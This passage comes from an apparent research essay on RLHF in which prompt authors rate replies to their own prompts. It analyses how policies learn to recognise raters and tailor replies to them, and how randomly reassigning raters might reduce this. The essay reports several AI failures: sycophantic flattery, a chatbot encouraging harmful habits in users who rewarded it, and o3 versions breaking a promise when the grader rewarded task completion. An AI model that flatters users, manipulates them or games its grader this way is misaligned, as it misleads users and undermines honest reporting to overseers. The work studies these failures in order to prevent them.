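The sum runs over all the raters. Here p(r | x) is the probability that rater r will judge the reply, given the full prompt x, and u_r(x, y) is the probability that r approves of reply y. With self-rating, the rater is the author, so p(r | x) is the probability that r wrote the prompt. Each clue to authorship raises this probability for one person, whose taste then has more influence on which reply is best. Without self-rating, for instance if developers drew raters at random, the clues would have no such effect.

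Suppose four raters each write a quarter of the prompts and rate the replies. A plain reply wins approval from any of them 70% of the time. A reply fitted to one rater wins that person's approval 90% of the time and the others' 50% of the time. If the policy guesses the author correctly with probability q and fits its reply to the guess, its approval rate is

0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

| Chance of guessing the author correctly | Approval for fitted replies | Approval for plain replies |
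|---|---|---|
| 25% (random guessing) | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 82% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 70% |

Fitting the reply to the rater earns more approval on average when q exceeds 0.5. This threshold depends on how much approval a wrong guess loses. If the other raters approved of a misdirected reply 60% of the time instead of 50%, the threshold would fall to one third.

A single habit can be enough to pass the threshold. Suppose one of the four raters writes "definately" in 10% of prompts and the other three do so in 1%. A prompt with this misspelling comes from the first rater with probability

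0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 77%

and a reply fitted to that rater wins approval 81% of the time. Most of the rater's prompts don't contain the misspelling, and for those the plain reply remains the better choice unless there are other clues.

A policy can gain approval by fitting its replies to the authors it recognises reliably, even if its average recognition rate is modest. For example, a policy might identify the author correctly 95% of the time on half the prompts and 25% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. It would win approval 74% of the time if it fitted every reply, but 79% of the time if it fitted only its replies to the first half and gave plain replies to the rest.

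A model can learn to fit its replies to a rater without aiming to please anyone in particular. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters that improve its results on recent examples. If long replies score better on prompts with a certain misspelling, these changes strengthen the connection between the misspelling and long replies.

### Through a reward model that never sees an ID

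The policy usually learns from a reward model rather than directly from the raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) formally describes this arrangement as one in which raters have their own utilities for replies, but the developer trains one reward model on everyone's choices without including who made each choice in its input.

The prompt can supply the missing information. In the previous section's example, Ana chose a long reply over a short one 82% of the time, and Ben did so 27% of the time. Suppose they write equal numbers of prompts and rate the replies to their own. Ana opens 90% of her prompts with "Hi there", and Ben opens 10% of his that way. The reward model's best prediction is then an average of their choices, weighted by who probably wrote the prompt:

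- With the greeting, the long reply wins 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 76.5% of the time.
- Without the greeting, it wins 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.27 = 32.5% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these percentages mean that the reward model scores the long reply about 1.2 points higher on prompts with the greeting, and the short reply about 0.7 points higher on prompts without it. The model has learned that people who write "Hi there" tend to choose longer replies, but it has learned nothing about Ana as a person.

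The next step is to train the policy against these scores. Developers usually want high scores without letting the policy drift too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(k × r(x, y))

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1, and k measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the policy can give only the long or the short reply, and starts by giving each half the time:

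| Prompt | Long replies before training | After weak optimisation (k = 1) | After strong optimisation (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Hi there" | 50% | 76.5% | 97% |
| Without it | 50% | 32.5% | 10% |

With k = 1, the policy gives long replies exactly as often as the raters would choose them. With k = 3, it amplifies a moderate difference in the ratings so much that the greeting largely determines the length of the reply.

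Training may use Ana's and Ben's prompts or prompts from elsewhere, and afterwards the policy answers the public. A user who writes "Hi there" then gets a long reply, even if they prefer short ones. Fitting replies to raters can therefore affect people who never rated anything but whose prompts resemble an annotator's.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal problem. When people write prompts and rate the replies, a hidden trait of the person, called a confounder, can influence both the prompt and the rating. In their example, the users are medical experts and untrained people. The experts ask more about niche topics, get replies full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model trained on this data can't separate the topic's effect on the ratings from the effect of the users' expertise. A patient with a rare disease who asked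 a niche question might then get an answer suited to a doctor.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar believe they are the first to address this kind of confounding explicitly in preference learning for AI alignment. Their example concerns a trait many people share, but the argument also applies to a trait only one person has, so a single annotator with thousands of comparisons could count as a group.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a toy experiment in which the researchers recovered the separate preferences of two annotators from comparisons that didn't show who had made them. But they had designed the training method to assume that there were two annotators. An ordinary reward model has no such assumption built in, so it depends more on clues in the prompts.

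The reward model also has to learn these clues alongside much stronger patterns, such as a general preference for correct answers. Recognising a personal habit improves its predictions much only if the habit occurs often and the person's taste differs noticeably from other people's. The annotators who label the most examples are therefore again the most likely to be affected.

Direct preference optimization shortens the path, because without a reward model the policy itself learns the connection between a prompt and its author's choice.

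### Through feedback from users

Developers who train on thumbs-up buttons and similar feedback from chat users are using self-rated data on a very large scale.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested such training at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot could mark a reply with a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would send a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

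The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and with too much optimisation the model began to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety also fell. The model had learned an easy way to exploit users' behaviour, but the habit was common to users in general, and the model repeated the same farewell to everyone rather than adapting to a particular person.

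Recognising users helps a reward model more when it learns from hearts and thumbs than when it learns from comparisons, because some users send hearts freely and others never do. This generosity would cancel out in a comparison between two replies, but when users rate a single reply, a reward model predicts the rating better if it can recognise generous users. The policy can't benefit from their generosity, because it can't choose whom it talks to. But a reward model that has learned to recognise types of user to predict their ratings could also use that ability to learn what each type likes.

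The best-known failure linked to user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A few days earlier, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. In neither account did OpenAI isolate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the update's other changes, which included how the model used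 memory and newer data.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers did say the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

ChatGPT's memory feature, which can give the model information about the rater directly, may also have contributed to sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make this worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

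### Simulated users who rewarded different things

No published experiment appears to have shown a policy recognising one paid rater by their style and fitting its replies to that person. In the nearest experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, to win good ratings from users simulated by another language model.

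In the main setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as gambling, theft or heavy drinking. The researchers created two kinds of user. Those they called gameable gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others did not. Each message came with a short profile of the user's age, job, history and character traits. The traits suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that the others were independent.

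Training proceeded in rounds:

1. The chatbot answered a new batch of users.
2. The simulated users rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers took the top sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones.
4. They trained the chatbot on both sets with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, then started again.

The chatbot learned to encourage gameable users in their harmful behaviour and kept giving appropriate replies to the others, even when only 2% of users were gameable. This follows from the formula for expected approval. Encouraging everyone would have lost the chatbot good ratings from the other 98%, so it got the highest total by treating the two groups differently.

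The way examples were selected may have made it easier to learn from such a small group. If all the conversations with gameable users had reached the top sixteenth, that 2% of users would have supplied 32% of the good examples. In ordinary training on comparisons, a rater who provides 2% of the choices has only about 2% of the influence.

An obvious objection is that a profile describing someone as gullible almost tells the model what to do. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other clues, with half the users gameable:

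| What distinguished gameable users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| The message made the difference fairly clear, with no profile | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the original profiles |
| The message gave little away, with no profile | It had trouble telling users apart after one turn, but not after two |
| Nothing in the opening message | Harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others |
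| Favourite colour in the profile, red or blue | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the original profiles |

The favourite colour is the clue most like an annotator's verbal habit, because it has no logical connection with what the user wants to hear, so the chatbot could learn the link only from the ratings. It may have learned faster with colours than with descriptions of users as gullible because such descriptions make a safety-trained model more careful. However, the colours were a much more reliable clue than a writing habit, since every profile contained one and each colour marked half of all users.

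The chatbot could distinguish the users with identical openings only by how they responded to its first reply. A model could recognise an annotator in the same way if the annotator talks to it for several turns and rates each reply, even if the first message reveals nothing.

The chatbot learned to recognise types of user rather than individuals, because Williams and colleagues generated so many profiles that none came up twice. A language model followed instructions to produce the users' ratings, which were probably more consistent than a person's would be. The experiment shows that training can connect an arbitrary clue with a difference in what raters reward, but not how faint the clue or how small the difference can be.

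Williams and colleagues also argue that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The main exception they give is annotators who talk to the model themselves, as Anthropic's workers did in 2022, because those conversations reveal information that the model could use to tailor its behaviour to each annotator. This is close to a description of the identity channel, but they did not test it.

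Ordinary tests could easily miss this tailoring. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A model that had adapted to 20 annotators might also seem normal in any test that used other people's prompts.

### Agreement with the person who rates

When people rate replies to their own prompts, a model can also get good ratings by agreeing with any opinion in the prompt. This sycophancy is the simplest way to fit a reply to its rater, because the model doesn't need to recognise anyone's style.

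Anthropic's 2022 data favours agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of the data. They had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. Predictions based on these features matched the worker's choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

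Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of the workers' choices. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies also had an advantage. In this dataset the user and the rater were the same person, so the identity channel would produce this result, but so would a general preference for agreeable replies, whoever had written the prompt.

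Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that this second explanation is at least partly right. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. Crowdworkers other than that user then chose between a reply that corrected the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. Five people judged each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts, and the workers couldn't look anything up. Even so, agreement has some advantage when people aren't rating replies to their own messages.

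Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a rater might prefer a reply that agrees with the user. The reply may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and prefer the reply that matches it. The second reason should be strongest when the rater wrote the prompt. They therefore conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own prompts than when other people rate them, and call this the author-coupling conjecture. They did not test it, and nobody else appears to have.

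Shapira and colleagues tested how a reward model's bias towards agreement passes to a policy. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more replies per prompt led to more agreement where the reward model favoured it, and to more correction on the other prompts.

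Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model with this bias can favour opposite answers to the same question, depending on which view the prompt expresses. The policy then gives two people with opposite beliefs different answers, each matching what that person already believes.

Ratings are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models from five families, at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely gave up a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training gave up answers to some extent. That further training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, before any training on preferences.

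Sharma and colleagues found something similar in Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy increased during that training. But when they used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of several replies from another model, two forms of sycophancy became less common. Reward models trained partly on self-rated data can therefore reduce sycophancy in some conditions and increase it in others.

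### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

So far, the policy has learned to link a clue directly to a kind of reply. A more capable model could also form a belief about who or what will judge its reply, work out what that judge would rate highly, and reply accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to such beliefs. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

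Researchers changed what a model believed by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the automated grader that scores the model's code prefers one programming style and users prefer another. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, it was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

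In earlier trials, a model that learned only that the grader liked a style might have adopted it because it inferred that users liked it too. The researchers ruled out this explanation with the swap, which gave the grader and the users opposing preferences.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or invented European regulations. When the documents described a conflict between two of these alternatives, the results changed much less during training. Beliefs about the grader in particular therefore became more influential.

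Højmark and colleagues also made a model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
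|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped breaking them when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

These results make the identity channel more plausible because they show that a model can adapt to what it believes its judge prefers, even when the prompt doesn't mention the judge. But the researchers supplied those beliefs, and the judge was an automated program with fixed preferences. To adapt to a paid rater, a model would have to identify the person from a prompt and learn their preferences from past ratings. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that the behaviour depends on the setting. A model may reason openly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments,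 but in ordinary chat it may rely on simpler habits that tend to satisfy users.

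## What reassigning comparisons removes and what it leaves

To close the identity channel, a developer has to get someone other than the prompt's author to rate the replies, and choose that person without regard to the prompt. If the same colleague always rates the replies to Ana's prompts, a model that recognises Ana can still fit its replies to that colleague.

### When the prompt no longer predicts the rater

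A policy's expected approval depends on p(r | x), the probability that rater r will judge the reply to prompt x. If the developer draws raters independently of the prompt, this probability is the same for every prompt:

p(r | x) = p(r)

The best reply is then the one that maximises

Σ_r p(r) × u_r(x, y)

where p(r) is rater r's share of all the ratings. The prompt still matters, because raters judge each reply as an answer to it. But clues to the author no longer change whose taste counts, so the policy does best with the reply that the pool likes most on average.

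In the earlier example with four raters, a reply fitted to one of them wins that person's approval 90% of the time and the others' 50% of the time. With a random rater, it wins

(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 60%

of the time, compared with 70% for a plain reply. This is true even if the policy recognises every author perfectly.

The same happens with Ana and Ben. If each prompt goes to one of them at random, the long reply wins 54% of the time, whether or not the prompt has the greeting "Hi there". After strong optimisation (k = 3), the policy gives long replies to about 63% of both kinds of prompt. When Ana and Ben rated replies to their own prompts, the policy gave long replies to 97% of prompts with the greeting and 10% of those without.

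Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a version of this change with Anthropic's 2022 data. Because the workers wrote different prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, the type of prompt revealed the rater's goal. The researchers used a version of the data with artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as how a rater concerned with harmlessness would judge an ordinary request for help. They then varied how often the type of prompt matched the goal in training, from always to half the time, which is what random assignment would produce. These are the results for their simplest reward model:

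| Training examples in which prompt type matched the goal | Accuracy on matching test examples | Accuracy on mismatched test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% |

Random assignment raised accuracy on mismatched examples by 5 points and lowered it on matching ones by 3. When type and goal always matched, the model couldn't separate their effects. Two more elaborate designs did no better on the mismatched examples in that condition, which suggests that developers can't easily repair such data after collecting it. But the simulation had only two kinds of rater, and the reward model received the rater's goal as part of its input, so the results don't show what happens when a model has to recognise individuals from their writing.

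Raters who can skip tasks may undo random assignment. If one of them skips every prompt about football, a football prompt again gives a clue to who will rate the reply. Developers can avoid this by removing unsuitable prompts before they assign raters at random.

### The leak from barring authors

An obvious rule is to forbid people to rate replies to their own prompts and to draw the rater from everyone else. But a model that recognises the author then knows one person who won't be the rater. With n equally active people, this knowledge is worth

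log₂(n) − log₂(n − 1) = log₂(n / (n − 1)) bits

where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

| People in the pool | Information about the rater if authors rate | Information if authors are barred |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.32 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With only two people, barring each from rating comparisons on their own prompts achieves nothing, because recognising the author reveals that the other person will rate. With 20, recognising the author reveals very little about the rater unless one person does a large share of the rating. Barring someone who would otherwise rate a quarter of the comparisons reveals 0.42 bits about the rater on that person's prompts, even in a pool of hundreds.

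In a small pool, barring people from rating replies to their own prompts can teach the policy to give someone a format they dislike. Suppose three of four people approve of bulleted lists 80% of the time, and the fourth, Dan, approves of them 20% of the time. All four approve of plain paragraphs 70% of the time. Lists average 65% approval, so if raters are chosen at random from all four people, the policy does best by writing paragraphs for everyone. Under the rule, only the three people who like lists rate replies to Dan's prompts, so lists get 80% approval there. On anyone else's prompts, Dan is one of the three possible raters, and approval of lists averages 60%. The policy now does best by giving lists to Dan, the only person who dislikes them, and paragraphs to everyone else.

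Developers can avoid this leak by including the prompt's author when they pick raters at random. In a pool of 20 equally active people, authors would then rate 5% of the replies to their own prompts, and a model could infer nothing about the rater from the prompt. Developers can also have one group write the prompts and a separate group rate the replies, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, whose prompts came from chatbot users.

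### Routing by subject, language or shift

Drawing from the whole pool is often impractical, because someone who can't read Polish can't judge a reply in Polish. Developers therefore send some prompts only to people with the right language or expertise, and the subject then helps predict the rater. In the four-rater example, suppose all the prompts on one topic go to two of the raters. A reply fitted to one of them wins

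(0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 70%

of the time, which equals the plain reply. If the topic always goes to the same rater, the fitted reply wins 90% of the time. The policy can gain this approval without recognising the author, since the topic is enough.

The data that Wang and colleagues collected shows how different such groups can be. Their coding raters needed experience in software engineering, and their science raters needed a relevant degree. About 15% of the coding raters were in Egypt, compared with almost none of the general raters, and 25% were in the United States, compared with 57% of the general raters. Some groups may also have been very small. Only about 180 samples were in Polish, so five people could have rated them all.

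Some of the resulting differences are intentional. The coding raters had instructions to check that code contained enough comments, and the multilingual raters had to mark down replies in the wrong language. A policy should learn to apply each standard to the right kind of prompt. But if a group is so small that its standards include one person's habits, the policy can again learn to recognise that person. Drawing raters at random within each group therefore helps only if every group has enough people.

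Working hours can create a similar link. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that sustained strain may change what raters reward, whether or not a reply agrees with the user. Suppose night-shift workers write prompts and colleagues on the same shift rate the replies. If tired raters prefer short replies, a model could learn to give short replies to prompts that show signs of being written at night. The developer could break this link by collecting prompts from all shifts before assigning raters.

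### Conversations of several turns

If a stranger rates the first reply in a conversation, then writes the next message and rates the reply to it, self-rating has only moved to a later turn.

Raters can also leave traces without writing anything. In many projects, the reply that the rater chooses stays in the conversation, so the history records the rater's choices. Suppose a developer picks Ana or Ben at random to rate a whole conversation, with a long and a short reply to choose from at each turn. Ana chooses the long one 82% of the time and Ben 27%. If the first three replies in the history are all long, the odds that Ana is the rater are

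(0.82 / 0.27)³ ≈ 28 to 1

and the policy can safely give her another long reply.

A developer can prevent this by drawing a new rater for each turn, so that the messages and choices in the history come from other people. The prepared conversations that Wang and colleagues used also avoid the problem, because their history contains none of the raters' words or choices.

If the author continues the conversation and random strangers rate the replies later, the model can learn a good deal about the author's taste from the history, but that doesn't help it predict who will rate the next reply.

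### Rater information in the input

A developer can assign raters at random and still reveal who they are by leaving an ID, a vendor's name or a date in the text that the model receives. For example, each vendor's data might arrive with its own standard opening instruction. If the vendors' raters prefer different kinds of reply, the model can learn which kind goes with each instruction.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers used such a label on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to judge whether a user's suggested answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each prompt included a label describing how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers planned to train the model with many kinds of evaluator and then use it with the label for a strict one, hoping it would agree with fewer wrong answers.

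In a related experiment on bias, the model's behaviour followed the labels more closely than that of a control model trained with shuffled labels did. Shuffling removed the connection between the label and the evaluator, much as reassignment removes the connection between the author and the rater. A developer who wants the benefit of reassignment therefore has to remove such labels from the input or shuffle them too.

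### A rater who dominates the pool

Reassignment gives every prompt the same mix of raters, but one person may still supply a large share of the ratings. The arithmetic is the same as for guessing the author. In the four-rater example, a reply fitted to the busiest rater beats the plain one if that rater supplies more than half of the ratings, or more than a third if the others approve of the fitted reply 60% of the time. The policy would then fit its replies to that rater no matter who wrote the prompt.

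Anthropic's busiest workers in 2022 each supplied an estimated 4% of the ratings, far below either threshold. But if ten such workers all liked long replies, together they would supply 40% of the ratings. Limiting each person's share would stop one rater from dominating the average, but not a taste that many raters have in common. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn that a model trained on average preferences may serve some groups of users badly, even when prompts are assigned at random.

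### One rater or several

The independence argument works equally well whether each comparison goes to one random rater or to five. With five, each comparison gives more information about the pool of raters.

A single choice is weak evidence of a rater's preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one reply much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. In some of the remaining comparisons, they may have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than chosen the other reply.

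Raters also differ in how reliable they are. In the misconception experiment from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, some workers chose the truthful reply more often than others. When only one rater judges a comparison, the result depends heavily on which worker is drawn.

A reward model may memorise these single choices, especially if each one appears several times during training. It could learn that the long reply won on a certain prompt, even though it won only because Ana happened to rate that comparison. If developers then train the policy on the same prompts, its replies will partly reflect which rater was drawn for each prompt. This doesn't restore the identity channel, because a new prompt by the same author would go to a newly drawn random rater.

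With few examples, though, a reward model can also learn a false link between an author and a kind of reply. Suppose someone writes ten prompts, and strangers with no overall preference about length rate the replies. Their choices between longer and shorter replies will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and the reward model could then connect that author's style with long or short replies. For an author with thousands of prompts, such large imbalances are very unlikely.

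In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers tested for a related problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies to score well with one reward model and checked them with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The policies had started to exploit peculiarities of that reward model, which might have included memorised choices. But if the researchers split the data at random, the most prolific workers contributed to both halves, so the test would have missed any exploitation of those workers' habits.

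Having several people rate each comparison reduces the influence of any one choice, but on a fixed budget, three ratings per comparison leave money for only a third as many comparisons. Combining the ratings by majority vote can also exaggerate a preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. A reward model trained on single choices can learn this proportion, which corresponds to a lead of 0.4 points for A. If the developer records only the majority verdict of five raters, A wins 68% of the time and its lead grows to almost 0.8 points. Keeping all five choices as separate training examples avoids this.

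Wang and colleagues dropped samples with large disagreements because the disagreements suggested that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. But this also removes comparisons that show where people's tastes differ.

Authors could even remain among several raters. In the four-rater example, if the author and one stranger rate each reply, a reply fitted to the author gets 70% approval on average, the same as the plain reply. With two strangers, it gets 63%, less than the plain reply. The strangers would still have to be drawn at random, and if they disliked the fitted reply less, more of them would be needed to outweigh the author.

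### What all the raters have in common

Reassignment works by averaging over raters who differ, so it can't correct a weakness they share. If every rater is impressed by a confident tone, confident replies win no matter who rates them, and the policy can exploit this without any information about the rater.

Raters who don't know a prompt's author may also want the model to respect what the author says about themselves in the prompt. If someone mentions being a vegetarian and asks for a recipe, any sensible rater will prefer one without meat, and the model should adapt to the user in this way.

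Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate this kind of agreement from inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. They found that raters' preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where agreement was justified. In Anthropic's 2022 data, for instance, when the user made a correct factual claim, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Training on such choices could still teach a model to agree more generally, so a developer would have to count inappropriate agreement separately to judge whether reassignment has helped.

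Information about the user can also cause inappropriate agreement after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. With the profile, the models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. A conversation with a different user also increased inappropriate agreement, so the models weren't just adapting to the person asking. Changing the raters would leave all this information in the model's input.

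### Whether sycophancy should fall when strangers rate

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reassigning comparisons to strangers should reduce sycophancy, because a stranger is less likely than the prompt's author to share the belief in it. In their analysis, light optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic if the raters' choices imply a higher average score for agreeing replies than for correcting ones, and less sycophantic if they imply a lower one.

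The size of the effect depends on how common the belief is and on how raters who don't share it choose. Suppose raters who hold a misconception choose the reply that agrees with it 70% of the time. The table shows how often that reply wins in two invented cases. In the first, the other raters choose it 40% of the time. In the second, they choose it 55% of the time because it seems kinder.

| Raters who hold the misconception | Agreeing reply wins if the others choose it 40% of the time | Agreeing reply wins if the others choose it 55% of the time |
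|---|---|---|
| All (the authors rate) | 70% | 70% |
| Half | 55% | 62.5% |
| One in five | 46% | 58% |

Reassigning comparisons makes training discourage agreement if the misconception is rare and raters usually prefer the truth. If the misconception is common or raters value kindness, training still encourages agreement, but less strongly.

The same arithmetic applies to political opinions, but there is often no correct reply for the other raters to prefer. If most raters in the pool lean one way, reassignment could turn a model that agrees with each user into one that gives everyone the majority's view.

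Two experiments on advice about personal conflicts suggest that kindness matters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports both, each with about 800 people. In one, participants read about someone else's conflict, where most people had judged that person to be in the wrong. They saw a reply that either took that person's side or didn't, and answered questions from that person's perspective. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds.

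In both cases, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. The estimated advantage on a seven-point scale was 0.64 points for someone else's conflict and 0.46 points for their own, with overlapping margins of error. So the preference remained even when the conflict wasn't the participants' own. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, and asking people to imagine themselves as the user may have given them some of the author's point of view. A developer who gives strangers the same instruction might keep more of the sycophancy than one who asks them for their own judgement.

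Users also seem to rate a model lower when it agrees with them less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked to versions of an AI with different levels of sycophancy. They rated the objective version lower on respect and satisfaction than the unmodified version and the two sycophantic ones. This shows what a developer can expect when users rate their own conversations, but not whether strangers reading the same conversations would have rated the objective version higher.

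Existing datasets offer a tempting but poor comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user in three of them:

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Difference (points) | Difference for inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
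| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The small difference in Community Alignment fits the conjecture, since it is the only one of the three datasets with opening prompts that the raters hadn't written. But the raters wrote all the follow-up messages, and they discussed more personal and moral subjects. Zhang and colleagues also had a model write the replies in sets of four that represented diverse values, and in 70% of the pairs the two replies were equally agreeable. Any of these differences from the other two datasets could explain the smaller preference for agreement.

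Sycophancy should probably fall somewhat when strangers do the rating, most of all for mistakes that few of them share. The effect may be small in personal matters, where a stranger can sympathise with the user without sharing any of the user's beliefs.

### An experiment that would test reassignment

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models on authors' and strangers' ratings of the same replies. The simulation by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar comes closest, but it used artificial labels and two known goals. A direct test could have four stages:

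1. About 40 people each write several hundred prompts and choose between two replies to each.
2. Others rate the same pairs of replies under different rules. One set of ratings comes from raters drawn at random from the whole pool, one from a draw that excludes the author, and one from raters assigned by topic.
3. The researchers train a reward model and a policy on each set of ratings, using the same starting model and the same number of choices.
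4. The annotators express a new set of requests in their own words, so that each request exists in several styles. The policies answer every version, and each annotator rates replies to their own version and to other people's without knowing which is which.

If the identity channel is at work, the policy trained on authors' ratings should do better with an annotator when it answers that annotator's own version of a request. Some of this advantage could arise without the channel, for example because a reply uses the annotator's vocabulary. The policy trained with random raters would provide a measure of that baseline, and a larger advantage under authors' ratings would be evidence for the channel. The policies trained with barred authors and with topic routing would show how much of the channel's effect remains under each rule.

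The test needs to be fairly large. It needs about 8,700 ratings for each of the four rates to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference between two policies' advantages, if approval rates are near 50%. That is about 870 ratings per person, less than an estimated seventh of what each of Anthropic's busiest workers produced in 2022. In practice, more ratings would be needed because ratings by the same person aren't fully independent.

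To test the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, the researchers could also give the same policies prompts that contain false claims and count how often each policy endorses a claim it should have corrected. The prompts would need to cover both common and rare misconceptions, since reassignment should help more with the rare ones.

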